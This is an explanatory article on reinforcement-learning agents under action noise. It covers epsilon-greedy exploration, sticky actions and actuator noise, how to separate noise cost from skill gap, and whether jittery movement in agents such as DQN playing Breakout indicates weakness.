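# Interpreting apparent failures of reinforcement-learning agents under action noise

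## How an agent chooses actions, and where noise enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and collecting a numerical reward. A well-known example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They trained a separate network for each of 49 Atari 2600 video games, giving it little more than the screen image and the score. In one game, Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. DQN outscored a professional human tester at Breakout and learned to dig a tunnel round the side of the wall, so that the ball slips behind and destroys many bricks from the back.

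The agent's paddle jerks left and right for no visible purpose while the ball is far away. A participant in the discussion of the forum essay *Jitters No Evidence of Stupidity in RL* recalled that it moves much more smoothly once the ball is near. The software presses random buttons some of the time by design, and the paddle's position may not affect the score while the ball is at the top of the screen, so the twitching is not necessarily poor play. We need to know how the agent turns a picture into a button press, and where chance can change the result, to judge how much the twitching reveals.

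### States, actions, rewards and policies

The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. In Breakout, it consists of the remaining bricks, the paddle's position, and the ball's position and direction. A single frame does not show the ball's direction, so DQN received the four most recent frames together. An *action* is something the agent can do at a given moment. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the Atari software, lists four on its documentation page *Breakout*: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. In Breakout, it is the points for destroying a brick, which depend on the brick's colour. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1, so DQN learned a version of the game in which all bricks were worth the same number of points.

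The *return* is the total reward in an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

DQN used a discount factor γ of 0.99, so hitting a brick 100 decisions from now counted for about 0.37 times as much as hitting one now. Test scores in Atari games are undiscounted totals.

A *policy*, written π(a|s), is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into an action or into probabilities over actions. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. DQN's network estimates the action values under the best possible policy, with one estimate for each button. The *greedy rule* is to take the action with the highest estimate. Early estimates are almost useless, and an agent that followed the greedy rule from the start of training would seldom find out what the other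 buttons do. The agent therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best.

*Frame skipping* also affects how the play looks. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, but DQN chose an action only on every fourth frame, and the software repeated that action on the frames in between. DQN therefore made 15 decisions a second. Fixed frame skipping adds no randomness, but it makes every mistaken choice last four frames, or a fifteenth of a second.

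### Random choices that the designer adds

Action noise is any randomness that makes the executed action differ from the one the policy prefers. DQN's came from the *epsilon-greedy* rule. With probability ε the agent picks a button uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy action. Because the random pick can land on the greedy action by luck, the probabilities with |A| available actions are

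$$\pi(a \mid s) = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|} \ \text{ for the greedy action}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|} \ \text{ for each other action.}$$

In training, Mnih and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1.0, where every action is random, to 0.1 over the first million frames and then kept it at 0.1. In testing, the trained agent played each game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, with random starting conditions and ε at 0.05. The evaluators added this randomness to guard against overfitting, not for exploration. An Atari game is deterministic, so an agent without any randomness could earn its score by replaying one memorised sequence.

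An agent that makes 15 decisions a second with an ε of 0.05 chooses at random 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 times a second on average. In a game with four buttons, a quarter of these choices match the greedy action, which leaves about 0.56 departures from it a second, or one every 1.8 seconds. A five-minute game contains about 170 departures. Each lasts a fifteenth of a second unless the next decision prolongs it, and about 46% of seconds (0.95 to the power 15) contain no random choice.

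This is enough to make a paddle flick now and then, but an ε of 0.05 cannot explain a paddle that reverses several times every second. The rate of random choices also stays the same wherever the ball is, so if the paddle does become steadier as the ball approaches, most of the twitching has another source. The evidence that it becomes steadier is one person's memory of videos, not a measurement.

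The Breakout video that accompanies the 2015 paper shows the agent after 100, 200, 400 and 600 episodes of training. Neither the paper nor the caption gives the ε used, so the footage doesn't show how often the agent acted at random. If the team recorded training games, the agent made at least 1.5 random choices a second, and perhaps far more early on. Under the test settings it made 0.75 a second, and under the greedy rule it made none.

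Noise levels in different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers differ on whether a "random" action can be the one the agent intended. *MAVRL* (2026), a paper on learning reward functions from human feedback, adds random actions to small grid worlds with five possible moves. Its random move is always different from the intended one, so at a noise probability of 0.8 every move has a probability of 0.2 and the agent's choice no longer matters. Under the epsilon-greedy convention, the random move can be the intended one, so this happens only at ε = 1. Multiplying ε by 1 − 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, converts it to *MAVRL*'s noise probability. DQN's ε of 0.05 in Breakout, which has four actions, becomes 0.0375.

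### Random choices that belong to the policy

Many agents need no added ε because their policy is itself a set of probabilities. With a short list of actions the usual form is the *softmax*, which turns the network's score z for each action into a probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}$$

The temperature T controls how often the agent chooses lower-scoring actions. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the network commonly outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the agent draws its action from a Gaussian distribution: a = μ(s) + σ(s)ξ, where ξ is a standard normal random number.

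Epsilon-greedy noise is equally strong in every state, however much the choice of action matters, whereas softmax noise is strong where the actions' scores are close together and nearly vanishes where one action scores much higher than the rest. If a softmax agent in Breakout gives all four buttons equal scores while the ball is far from the paddle, it picks a button at random 15 times a second and the paddle shakes continually. When the ball arrives and one button scores much higher than the others, the shaking stops. DQN did not choose actions this way, but an agent that did would show the pattern the forum participant described.

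During training, such an agent normally draws its actions from these probabilities. In a test, the evaluator can keep sampling (the *sampled rule*) or always take the most probable action (the *greedy rule*). In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) compared Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), whose policy is probabilistic, with other algorithms including TD3, whose policy is deterministic. They removed SAC's sampling for the test to make the comparison fair. The trained network is the same under either rule, so a reader who sees only a score or a video needs to know which rule produced it.

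### Noise from the environment

Noise can also enter after the agent has chosen. The standard form in Atari testing is *sticky actions*, which Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed for training and evaluation alike. The agent asks for action a, and the environment executes

$$A_t = a \ \text{ with probability } 1-\varsigma, \qquad A_t = A_{t-1} \ \text{ with probability } \varsigma,$$

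where ς (a form of the Greek letter sigma) is the stickiness, usually 0.25. The number sounds severe. But the software makes the draw on every frame, not on every decision, and stops once the new action has taken effect. With a frame skip of four, a paddle told to turn round obeys on the first frame three times in four. It ignores the whole decision only once in 256 times (0.25 to the power 4), and the average delay is a third of a frame. Sticky actions make an agent slightly late. They never press a button that the agent did not itself ask for a moment earlier.

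An environment can instead replace the chosen action with a uniformly random one. The action probabilities are the same as in epsilon-greedy choice, but the random draw happens in the environment rather than in the agent. Machado and colleagues rejected this method for standard testing because it can interfere badly with a good policy. Their example is Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid and a single wrong hop can send it over the edge.

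The noise also depends on the version of the game. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the "v5" Atari environments repeat the previous action with 25% probability, while the "v4" ones never do. Older versions of Breakout also drew the frame skip at random from two, three or four frames, which changed how long an action lasted but not which action was taken. Two videos of Breakout may therefore show the same policy under different noise.

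### Noise from motors and joints

Robots have continuous commands, and their errors are more often small deviations than wrong buttons. The usual model adds a random number to the command:

$$\tilde a = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(-1,\ a + \sigma\xi)\bigr)$$

Here ξ is again a standard normal random number, drawn anew for each command, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The minimum and maximum keep the result between −1 and 1, the range that the motor accepts. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula in a simulated task of moving cubes. The same noise level applies during training and testing, so the reported success rates measure the agent's performance with noise rather than without it. Mild noise occasionally raised the success rates, which the paper attributes to the wider range of situations in the agent's data.

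*RobustVLA* (2025), a study of robot models that take camera images and written instructions, gives formulas for several errors that arise in real hardware: uniform and Gaussian disturbances for sensorimotor noise, random flips and sudden spikes for unexpected disturbances, and a constant offset for worn actuators. The offset shifts every command the same way every time, so averaging over repeated runs will not remove it, and it is not noise in the sense used here.

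Delay is another hardware fault that can look like a lack of skill. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari games with a camera pointed at the screen and servo motors that move a real joystick. About 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of the game, pass between an image appearing and the joystick reaching its position, excluding the time the network takes to choose an action. The agent also explores by the epsilon-greedy rule with a fixed ε, so a missed ball could come from a random action, the delay or the policy, and the three look much alike on video.

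| Form of action noise | Source | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy choice | Designer or evaluator | Yes, often decreasing | Optional; DQN used 0.05 |
| Softmax or Gaussian sampling | Policy | Yes | Only under the sampled rule |
| Sticky or random actions | Environment | If the settings include it | If the settings include it |
| Simulated actuator noise | Environment | Often | Often at the same level |
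| Real actuator noise | Hardware | Only if the agent trains on the machine | Whenever it runs on the machine |

### What resembles action noise

With action noise of the kinds above, the agent can still see where it has ended up. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, express this by folding the noise into the rules of the game. If P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and ρ(ã|a) the probability that the command a comes out as ã, then the agent in effect faces

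$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \int P(s' \mid s, \tilde a)\, \rho(\tilde a \mid a)\, d\tilde a .$$

This is an ordinary decision problem with less predictable consequences, and it has a best policy of its own. (Sticky actions fit too, provided the state includes the last executed action.)

*Observation noise* corrupts what the agent sees, õ = o + σξ, so the agent executes exactly the action its policy prefers, but for a false picture of the state. It can no longer be sure of the state and has to estimate it from what it has seen so far. Flageat and colleagues describe action noise as acting similarly to observation noise, which is reasonable if the concern is how widely returns vary from run to run. The difference matters for diagnosis, because a more precise motor does not correct errors from a bad camera. When Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on simulated walking and running, mild observation noise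 sharply reduced performance on the two harder tasks, while action noise caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels. They caution that the two noise scales are not directly comparable.

A deterministic policy can also look random. Mnih and colleagues plotted DQN's action values in Pong, a table-tennis game. At one moment, with the ball on its way, every action was worth about 0.7. Later, "up" stayed high while "down", which would have lost the ball, fell to −0.9. When the values are nearly equal, a change of a few pixels can alter which is highest, and the greedy rule then reverses the paddle. This probably explains much of the twitching viewers see in Breakout, though the Pong plot alone does not prove it. To check, one can set ε to zero, turn off sticky actions and fix the starting position. A trained DQN then plays the same game every time, so any remaining twitch comes from the policy.

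Noise is therefore one of three explanations to consider before concluding that an agent is weak. Another is that the reward did not favour the behaviour the observer expected, as when holding a paddle still earns no fewer points than moving it constantly. The third is that the test used the wrong rule for choosing actions, the wrong game settings or too few runs, and so measured something other than the agent's skill. The agent is weak if a better policy would have earned more in a sound test with the same noise and the same reward rules.

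## Competence, performance and the best score possible under noise

Someone who watches an agent fail sees what it did on one occasion but wants to know what it can do. Linguists and psychologists have long had the same problem with people. They distinguish *competence*, the underlying knowledge or ability, from *performance*, which is what someone does with it on a given occasion, including any effects of distraction or clumsiness.

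Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky and applies it to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, so we can infer almost nothing about their knowledge of English from the slip. By contrast, someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it.

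Sometimes an experimenter can remove the obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for where they land. This could be because they don't know that unsupported things fall, or because they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore designed a test that doesn't require infants to use their hands. In a puppet show, infants looked longer at an object that floated in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. Poor motor control is roughly the closest human equivalent to action noise.

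The same approach led to the opposite conclusion for chimpanzees. A chimpanzee might fail to speak only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone takes this as better evidence against chimpanzees' competence for language than their failure to speak English.

A trained agent is easier to study than a baby because we can run it thousands of times, with the noise on or off, without changing its policy. We can therefore measure the difference between competence and performance, once we decide whose competence we mean.

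### Whose competence is in question

"This network cannot play Breakout", "DQN cannot learn Breakout" and "neural networks cannot learn Breakout" are different claims, and a bad game is evidence mainly for the first. An algorithm produces a new policy each time it trains, so a claim about the algorithm requires several training runs, each with sensible settings and enough practice. A claim about a class of systems requires evidence from many algorithms, or an argument about what the class can't do.

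Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, trained DQN and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly, in 155 small environments with 25% sticky actions. Many of the environments were shortened Atari games. In Breakout cut to 200 steps, PPO reached the best possible average score of 3.08 points, while DQN never got above 0.78. Both had the same noise, so the noise does not explain DQN's low score.

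That result counts against the networks DQN produced in this experiment after five million steps of training. It is weaker evidence against DQN as an algorithm, because Mnih and colleagues' DQN agent outscored a professional tester at the full game. It is no evidence against deep reinforcement learning in general, since PPO did as well as any policy could.

One failure in the same experiment does apply to a whole class of policies, those that play a fixed sequence of actions. GORP, an algorithm designed for environments without chance, learns one such sequence and replays it whatever happens. It solved 26 of the 155 environments, against 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. More training would not fix this, because no fixed sequence can react when a sticky action leaves the paddle in the wrong place.

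Firestone discusses a class-level failure that was shown by experiment rather than by such an argument. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed about six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers the superficial explanations (eyesight, the choice of labels, a task tailored to humans) and finds that none fits. This is good evidence about the architectures tested, but a tenth design could still overturn the general claim, whereas no new design could overcome the limits of a fixed sequence of button presses.

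### Noise cost and skill gap

Let J_e(π) be the expected return of policy π at noise level e, meaning its average over a very large number of episodes. Let J\*_e be the highest expected return that any policy can reach at that noise level, and J\*_0 the highest without noise. The total shortfall of an agent then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{J^*_0 - J_e(\pi)}_{\text{total shortfall}} = \underbrace{(J^*_0 - J^*_e)}_{\text{noise cost}} + \underbrace{(J^*_e - J_e(\pi))}_{\text{skill gap}}$$

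The equation always holds because the two J\*_e terms cancel. The noise cost is the score that even a perfect agent would lose to the noise. The skill gap is what this agent loses beyond that, and a better policy could recover all of it under the same noise.

The skill gap can't be negative, since J\*_e is a maximum. For action noise, the noise cost can't be negative either. An agent in a noise-free environment could make the same random substitutions itself and score J\*_e, so J\*_0 must be at least as high. Agents sometimes score better after training and testing with mild noise, as in the cube-moving task described earlier. In these cases the noise has helped produce a better policy, which reduces the skill gap.

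The formula doesn't define what counts as noise. If the environment replaces one action in ten, no policy can prevent it. If the evaluator requires the agent to pick at random one time in ten, the calculation is the same, because moving the random choice from the agent into the environment doesn't change the best possible return. But if the agent is free to stop choosing at random and doesn't, the randomness is part of its policy, and the points it loses that way count toward the skill gap.

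### A ledge and a detour

Suppose an agent must reach a goal by either a narrow ledge, which takes 10 steps, or a safe detour, which takes 14. The agent loses 1 point per step. On the ledge, noise causes a fall with probability q at every step, and a fall deducts 100 points and ends the episode. The noise does not affect the detour.

The detour is worth −14 at any noise level. On the ledge, the agent takes its k-th step only if it has survived the k − 1 before it, which has probability (1 − q) to the power k − 1. Adding these up gives an expected (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)/q steps. The chance of falling somewhere along the way is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. Together,

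$$J_q(\text{ledge}) = -\bigl(1-(1-q)^{10}\bigr)\left(\frac{1}{q}+100\right).$$

With ε at 0.1 and four directions, one of them over the edge, the epsilon-greedy rule gives q = 0.025. On the ledge route, the agent then falls in 22.4% of episodes and takes 8.9 steps on average, for an expected return of about −31.3. The two routes have equal expected returns near q = 0.0043, or an ε of about 0.017.

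| Chance of a fall per step (q) | Ledge | Detour | Best possible | Noise cost | Skill gap, ledge-walker | Skill gap, detour-walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | −14.0 | −10.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | −11.0 | −14.0 | −11.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.0043 | −14.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −19.1 | −14.0 | −14.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 0.025 | −31.3 | −14.0 | −14.0 | 4.0 | 17.3 | 0 |

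At q = 0.025 the ledge-walker scores 21.3 points below the noise-free best of −10. Noise makes only 4 of those points unavoidable, and the other 17.3 are skill gap. A common shortcut is to run the same policy with and without noise and blame the noise for the difference. Here that difference is also 21.3 points, so the shortcut would attribute the whole loss to noise, even though the agent could have avoided the random falls by taking a route away from the ledge.

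The noise cost stops rising at 4 because noise doesn't affect the detour. Beyond the break-even point, the avoidable share of the ledge-walker's losses grows with noise, from 56% at q = 0.01 to 81% at q = 0.025. Without the detour, the best possible return at q = 0.025 would be −31.3, and the whole shortfall would be noise cost. A video of the falls would look the same with or without the detour, so we also need to know what else the agent could have done.

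The detour-walker has the opposite problem. If it trained at q = 0.025, it found the best policy for that noise level. With the noise off, it earns −14 where −10 is possible, so it appears 4 points too cautious, walking round a ledge that is no longer dangerous. Removing the obstacle and looking again, which worked with the infants, can therefore make a well-adapted agent look worse. A noise-free test shows only whether a policy suits a noise-free world, so judging whether the agent chose well under noise requires J\*_e.

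### Cliff walking

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning has a similar task. An agent crosses a grid from start to goal along the edge of a cliff. Each move costs 1 point, and stepping off the cliff costs 100 and sends the agent back to the start, so one episode can contain several falls. Two algorithms learn the task with ε fixed at 0.1. After each move, both adjust their estimate of the action's value towards a target:

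$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a) \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent actually takes there, which may be random. Q-learning computes its estimates as if the best action will follow, so for squares along the edge they leave out the danger of a random step sideways, which Sarsa's estimates include. Q-learning therefore learns the shortest path, right along the edge, while Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

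In the textbook's graph of 500 episodes, Sarsa settles at roughly −25 points per episode and Q-learning at roughly −50. The best possible return under this noise must be at least as high as Sarsa's, so Q-learning has a skill gap of at least about 25 points. The textbook also calls Q-learning's path optimal, which is true for an agent that makes no random moves. If ε shrank gradually to zero, both algorithms would end up on the path along the edge. Whether Q-learning has learned the wrong thing depends on whether the random moves will continue after training. They can usually be stopped if they come from exploration, but a faulty motor will keep causing them.

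The same ε can also do very little harm. In another of the textbook's grids, a crosswind pushes the agent off course and the shortest route takes 15 moves. Long after Sarsa's greedy policy had become optimal, its episodes with ε at 0.1 still averaged about 17 moves, so the noise can account for at most about 2 extra moves per episode. No square on that grid carries a heavy penalty, so a stray step adds only the moves needed to make up for it.

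### When nobody knows the best score

We can calculate J\*_e by hand when there are two routes. In most tasks that people care about, nobody knows it, so an evaluator has to use a substitute.

The most accurate way to find the best score possible under noise is with a planner, a program that computes the best policy from the full rules of the environment, including the noise. A planner needs a complete list of states. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan used a program to list every state of 155 benchmark environments. Laidlaw and colleagues also added sticky actions to these environments and calculated the exact optimum for each.

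Some of these optima are surprisingly low. In Pong cut to 20 steps, the best possible average is −1.01, and both PPO and DQN scored −1.0. A viewer who saw the agent lose a point might think it played badly, although no policy could have done better on average. In the 100-step version, the optimum is −1.41, while PPO scored −5.11 and DQN −4.18, so most of the loss was avoidable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best policy averages 22.5 points in 15 steps, and both algorithms scored zero. These figures give the skill gap, but measuring how much noise lowers the best possible score would also require the optimum without sticky actions.

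The recorded scores probably understate the skill gap a little. The researchers tested each agent every 10,000 steps, averaged its score over 100 episodes, and recorded the best average. Over five million steps, each agent has 500 tests, and the best result can exceed its true average by luck. Several recorded scores are higher than the optimum.

Full-length games have far too many states for this kind of calculation, but one can build an environment small enough to plan in. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides artificial environments in which the user sets the noise separately from every other source of difficulty, such as delayed rewards. The environments used in its experiments had eight states and eight actions, and DQN finished a training run in about 35 seconds on a laptop. But the noise in these discrete environments sends the agent to a random wrong state,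 which can be much more drastic than pressing a wrong button. An algorithm that copes badly there might still cope with sticky actions.

An agent can also be compared with a human, provided that the human works under the same noise. In *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics*, Richtmann, Schmiesing and colleagues (2024) trained agents to steer a laser beam into an optical fibre by tilting two mirrors. The motors were so imprecise that they could not reliably return to an earlier position. The researchers measured how long the agents (100 trials each) and a human expert (25 trials) took to get 90% of the light into the fibre. The agents were generally faster than the expert but took longer in a few cases.

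Richtmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The expert turned knobs by hand, which avoided the motor noise, and could watch the power change continuously, but the agent could move all four axes at once. The expert's score without the noise stands in for J\*_0. Estimating J\*_e would have required the expert to use the same motors.

The comparison is still useful for judging peak efficiency. The highest efficiency the experimenter saw was 92%, and the agent's highest was 93%, with a measurement error of 2%. If 92% is close to the physical limit, the agent's total shortfall in peak efficiency is near zero, and so are both of its parts. The imprecise motors may have made the agent slower and less reliable, but they did not stop it from finding a good alignment.

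Comparisons with humans also need a measured human score. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a critic who says any person would have caught the ball may be imagining a person with steady hands and no delay.

The remaining substitute for J\*_e is the score of a new agent trained under the test's noise. No policy can beat J\*_e, so if the new agent outscores the old one, the old one's skill gap is at least the difference between their scores. If it doesn't, we learn much less, because noise can impair learning as well as execution.

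Bordne and Biedenkapp give evidence of this damage in their study of simulated walking and running. They reset the networks' weights every 200,000 steps to restore *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. The reset agents had a higher combined score than ordinary SAC agents at every level of action noise and observation noise. So part of the ordinary agents' shortfall was skill gap, which an evaluator who used their scores as J\*_e would have counted as noise cost.

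Resets did not help on the easiest of the three tasks, and the link between lost plasticity and poor scores appeared only at the highest level of action noise. The study also did not test directly whether lost plasticity causes the failures. But the cause hardly matters for choosing a reference score. It is safer to train several agents by different methods, some with less noise than the test will have, and to take the best score among them.

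In the same study, rising noise lowered the scores of all methods and compressed the attainable range towards the random floor, the return of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. A difference of a few points therefore means more under heavy noise than under light noise. To allow for this, Bordne and Biedenkapp rescaled the scores separately for each task and noise level:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{J_e(\pi) - \text{random floor}}{\hat J_e - \text{random floor}}$$

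Ĵ_e is the mean score of the best method tried, which stands in for the unknown J\*_e. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the random floor is 50 and the best score is 850 without noise and 250 with it. An agent that scores 80 points below the best loses 10% of the available range without noise and 40% with it. If the best method tried is itself far from optimal, the normalised score will be too high for every agent.

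Epsilon-greedy noise compresses the skill gap to zero at ε = 1, because every action is then random whatever the agent's policy, and J\*_e equals the random floor. The normalised score becomes zero divided by zero, and a skilled agent can't be distinguished from an unskilled one by its results.

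## Whether jittery movement shows weakness

An evaluator who knows the best score possible under noise can calculate an agent's skill gap, but most people see only a video of the agent. Often the oddest thing in the video is *jitter*, rapid alternation between actions that seem to cancel each other. The 2021 forum essay on jitters mentioned at the start argues that jitter isn't evidence of stupidity. Its author used to think less of an agent after watching it move, but came to regard this as a bias.

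### The argument that movement is free

Movement uses energy that an animal must replace by finding food, and violent movement can injure it. Evolution has therefore selected against wasted motion, and an animal that trembles continually is usually ill or hurt. Because this is true of the animals we meet, we probably assume without thinking that a jittery agent is weak too.

Most trained agents have no store of energy to run down and no body to injure, and their training maximises reward alone. If the reward includes no penalty for moving, training does not discourage useless movement.

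Doing nothing is also just another action for the agent. A typical game agent with fifteen actions represents each one as a row of fifteen numbers, a single 1 and fourteen 0s, and "do nothing" differs from "jump" only in the position of the 1. A person who lets go of the controls can relax their hands and think about the next few moves, but an agent gets no such benefit because its network does the same amount of computation at every step, whichever action it chose last.

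Where actions hardly affect the reward, then, even a very good agent has no more reason to hold still than to shake. Shaking can still show weakness when the task needs precision, such as threading a needle, or when movement itself has drawbacks. A physical robot draws current and wears out its gears, and some simulated tasks subtract points for large motor commands, so one has to check each task for such drawbacks.

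The essay also suggests, as a more speculative claim, that jitter may sometimes be the best thing to do. A person whose battery won't fit wiggles it before stopping to think, because wiggling takes less effort. An agent can't choose to think harder, but when no action is clearly best, trying many in quick succession may give it more chances of stumbling on a reward. A participant in the discussion suggested that in Breakout, a shaking paddle acts as a wider one and makes up for uncertainty about where the ball is. That seems doubtful, since the paddle is still in only one place when the ball arrives. The essay's main argument doesn't depend on this speculative claim.

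### The action gap

We can make "hardly affect the reward" exact. The *action gap* in a state is the value of the best action minus the value of the second-best:

$$\Delta(s) = Q^*(s, a_1) - Q^*(s, a_2)$$

Here Q\* is the action value under the best possible policy, a₁ is the best action and a₂ the second-best. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, studied what happens when the gap is small and the agent has only estimates of the values.

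Suppose the network's estimate for each action is the true value plus an error e(a). The estimates rank the second-best action above the best whenever e(a₂) − e(a₁) is larger than the gap Δ(s). If no error is larger than δ in size, this can happen only where the gap is at most 2δ, so an agent that chooses the second-best action loses at most 2δ in value. In a game where a point is worth 1 and every estimate is accurate to within 0.01, an agent that makes this mistake loses at most 0.02 points.

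The errors in the agent's value estimates shift a little with every change in the picture. These shifts don't affect its choice when one action is much better than the others. When the best actions are almost equally good, the shifts can change which one the agent picks, but this barely reduces its expected reward. This is probably what happens with DQN's paddle in Breakout. Atari games contain many states like this because, as Bellemare and colleagues point out, a single action has little effect on the game. An agent that moves the wrong way can usually correct the mistake a fifteenth of a second later.

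The gap measures how much an agent loses by making one wrong choice and then playing perfectly, and it can lose more by repeating the mistake. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. Each slice earns 1 point but has an even chance of sending the agent permanently to a bad state, which is just bad enough that abstaining is better by a small amount g. An agent that eats one slice and then abstains loses g. An agent whose estimates are off by g may eat every time and lose g/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly 2g with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The loss stays that small only because the agent soon reaches the bad state and has no more choices to make. An agent that loses 2δ at every step forever loses 2δ/(1 − γ) in total, or 200δ at the same discount factor.

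So a steady error can do more harm than jitter. A paddle that alternates between left and right stays roughly where it is, but one that always goes left because of an equally small difference in estimated value ends up against the wall. Bellemare and colleagues saw a similar failure in a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal a kilometre away, with a new action every hundredth of a second. With a coarse representation of the bicycle's state, the standard method at first produced policies that circled the goal for ever, which a bicycle can do without wobbling. Small action gaps had caused this complete failure, and a method that widened them soon produced policies that reached the goal.

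*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on rewards and policies in language models, proves that when several actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best action. In principle, then, even a tiny penalty for moving would make a perfect agent hold still whenever movement achieves nothing. For an agent with imperfect estimates, the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the errors, and a penalty that large can have unintended effects on what the agent learns.

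### The reply: jitter as a symptom

One reader of the essay accepted much of the argument but still found jitter troubling. The reader agreed that a small penalty for movement would remove much of it, and that a tactic which needs very rapid movement is not a flaw if the simulation is faithful. But the reader worried that if an agent flips between irrelevant actions, its value estimates must be rising and falling while the situation barely changes. An agent with accurate and robust estimates should keep rating "left" as best from one frame to the next. If a change of shade in a pixel at the edge of the screen can reverse the choice, the network is responding to something irrelevant to the game. The reader compared this to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to a network's input to cause a large error. An agent with that flaw may be just as fragile when the choice matters.

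Jitter may also slow learning. If an agent twitches a thousand times and then wins, the learning algorithm must determine which of those actions contributed, a problem known as credit assignment. It may reinforce twitches that merely happened to precede the win. The reader called such agents "superstitious". When an episode has few distinct actions, it is easier to tell which ones contributed. The problem is hardest for algorithms that credit every action in an episode with the final result. It is smaller for DQN, which updates each estimate from the reward and the estimated value one step later. The reader added that jitter resembles epsilon-greedy exploration, which they considered about the worst kind. Random moves that cancel each other seldom take an agent anywhere new.

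The reader's remaining evidence was that stronger systems tend to behave more like people. The agents that OpenAI and DeepMind trained to play hide-and-seek and similar games did not seem to shake as DQN did, and professional players found the style of AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, more human than that of weaker programs. On this view, jitter would be a sign of a skill gap. Even if a jittery agent outscores every human, its jitter strongly suggests that it could score even higher.

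One respondent in the same discussion conceded the point about exploration but not about trained policies. When actions are equally good even under the best policy, an agent still has to pick one, and its choice may change with every slight change in the input.

The reply is right that the estimates must be moving, but how far they move matters more than whether the choice flips. Two estimates that are both accurate to within 0.001 can switch order many times a second if the true values are equal. If the network's estimates vary by only a thousandth of a point during play, the flipping shows only that the actions are about equally good. The network has a fault if its estimates change by half a point between nearly identical frames, even if no harm resulted in that episode.

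Bellemare and colleagues' Atari experiments give the reply some support. They changed one line of DQN's learning rule so that training lowers each action's estimated value in proportion to how far it falls below the best action's. This technique, *advantage learning*, widens the gaps between the network's estimates without changing the game. In tests on 60 games with 25% sticky actions, it scored significantly higher than ordinary DQN in 37 games and lower in one. A variant that favours repeating the same action did better than plain advantage learning in 16 games and worse in 6.

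These results suggest that small gaps between DQN's estimates hid some real weaknesses. But Bellemare and colleagues did not count how often the agents reversed direction, so they did not show that the better agents jittered less. In Space Invaders, where they examined the estimates closely, the new rules also reduced DQN's overestimation of how well a game would go. That correction could have raised the scores regardless of any change in jitter.

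### Whether jitter fades when the stakes rise

Another reader pointed out that the essay's argument implies jitter should disappear where movement has consequences, for instance when the agent loses points for every second it takes or when a stray step would send it over an edge. The essay's author agreed and recalled videos that seemed to fit, including some of Breakout, but knew of no systematic study. Such a study could distinguish between two explanations, because jitter should fade as the action gap grows if it comes from indifference, but some of it should persist in important choices if it comes from estimates that are unstable everywhere.

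A fair test needs a measure of how much each choice matters that doesn't come from the network being tested. The greedy rule reverses the paddle only when two of the network's estimates swap rank, so the estimated gap will often be small around a reversal, whether or not jitter shows weakness. In a game emulator, a researcher can save the game at many moments, force each action in turn, let the agent play on and average the scores. The differences between the averages show how much each choice mattered to this agent. In the small environments for which Laidlaw and colleagues calculated exact optima, a program could compute the true action gap. The researcher would then plot reversals per second against the gap, with epsilon-greedy choices and sticky actions switched off.

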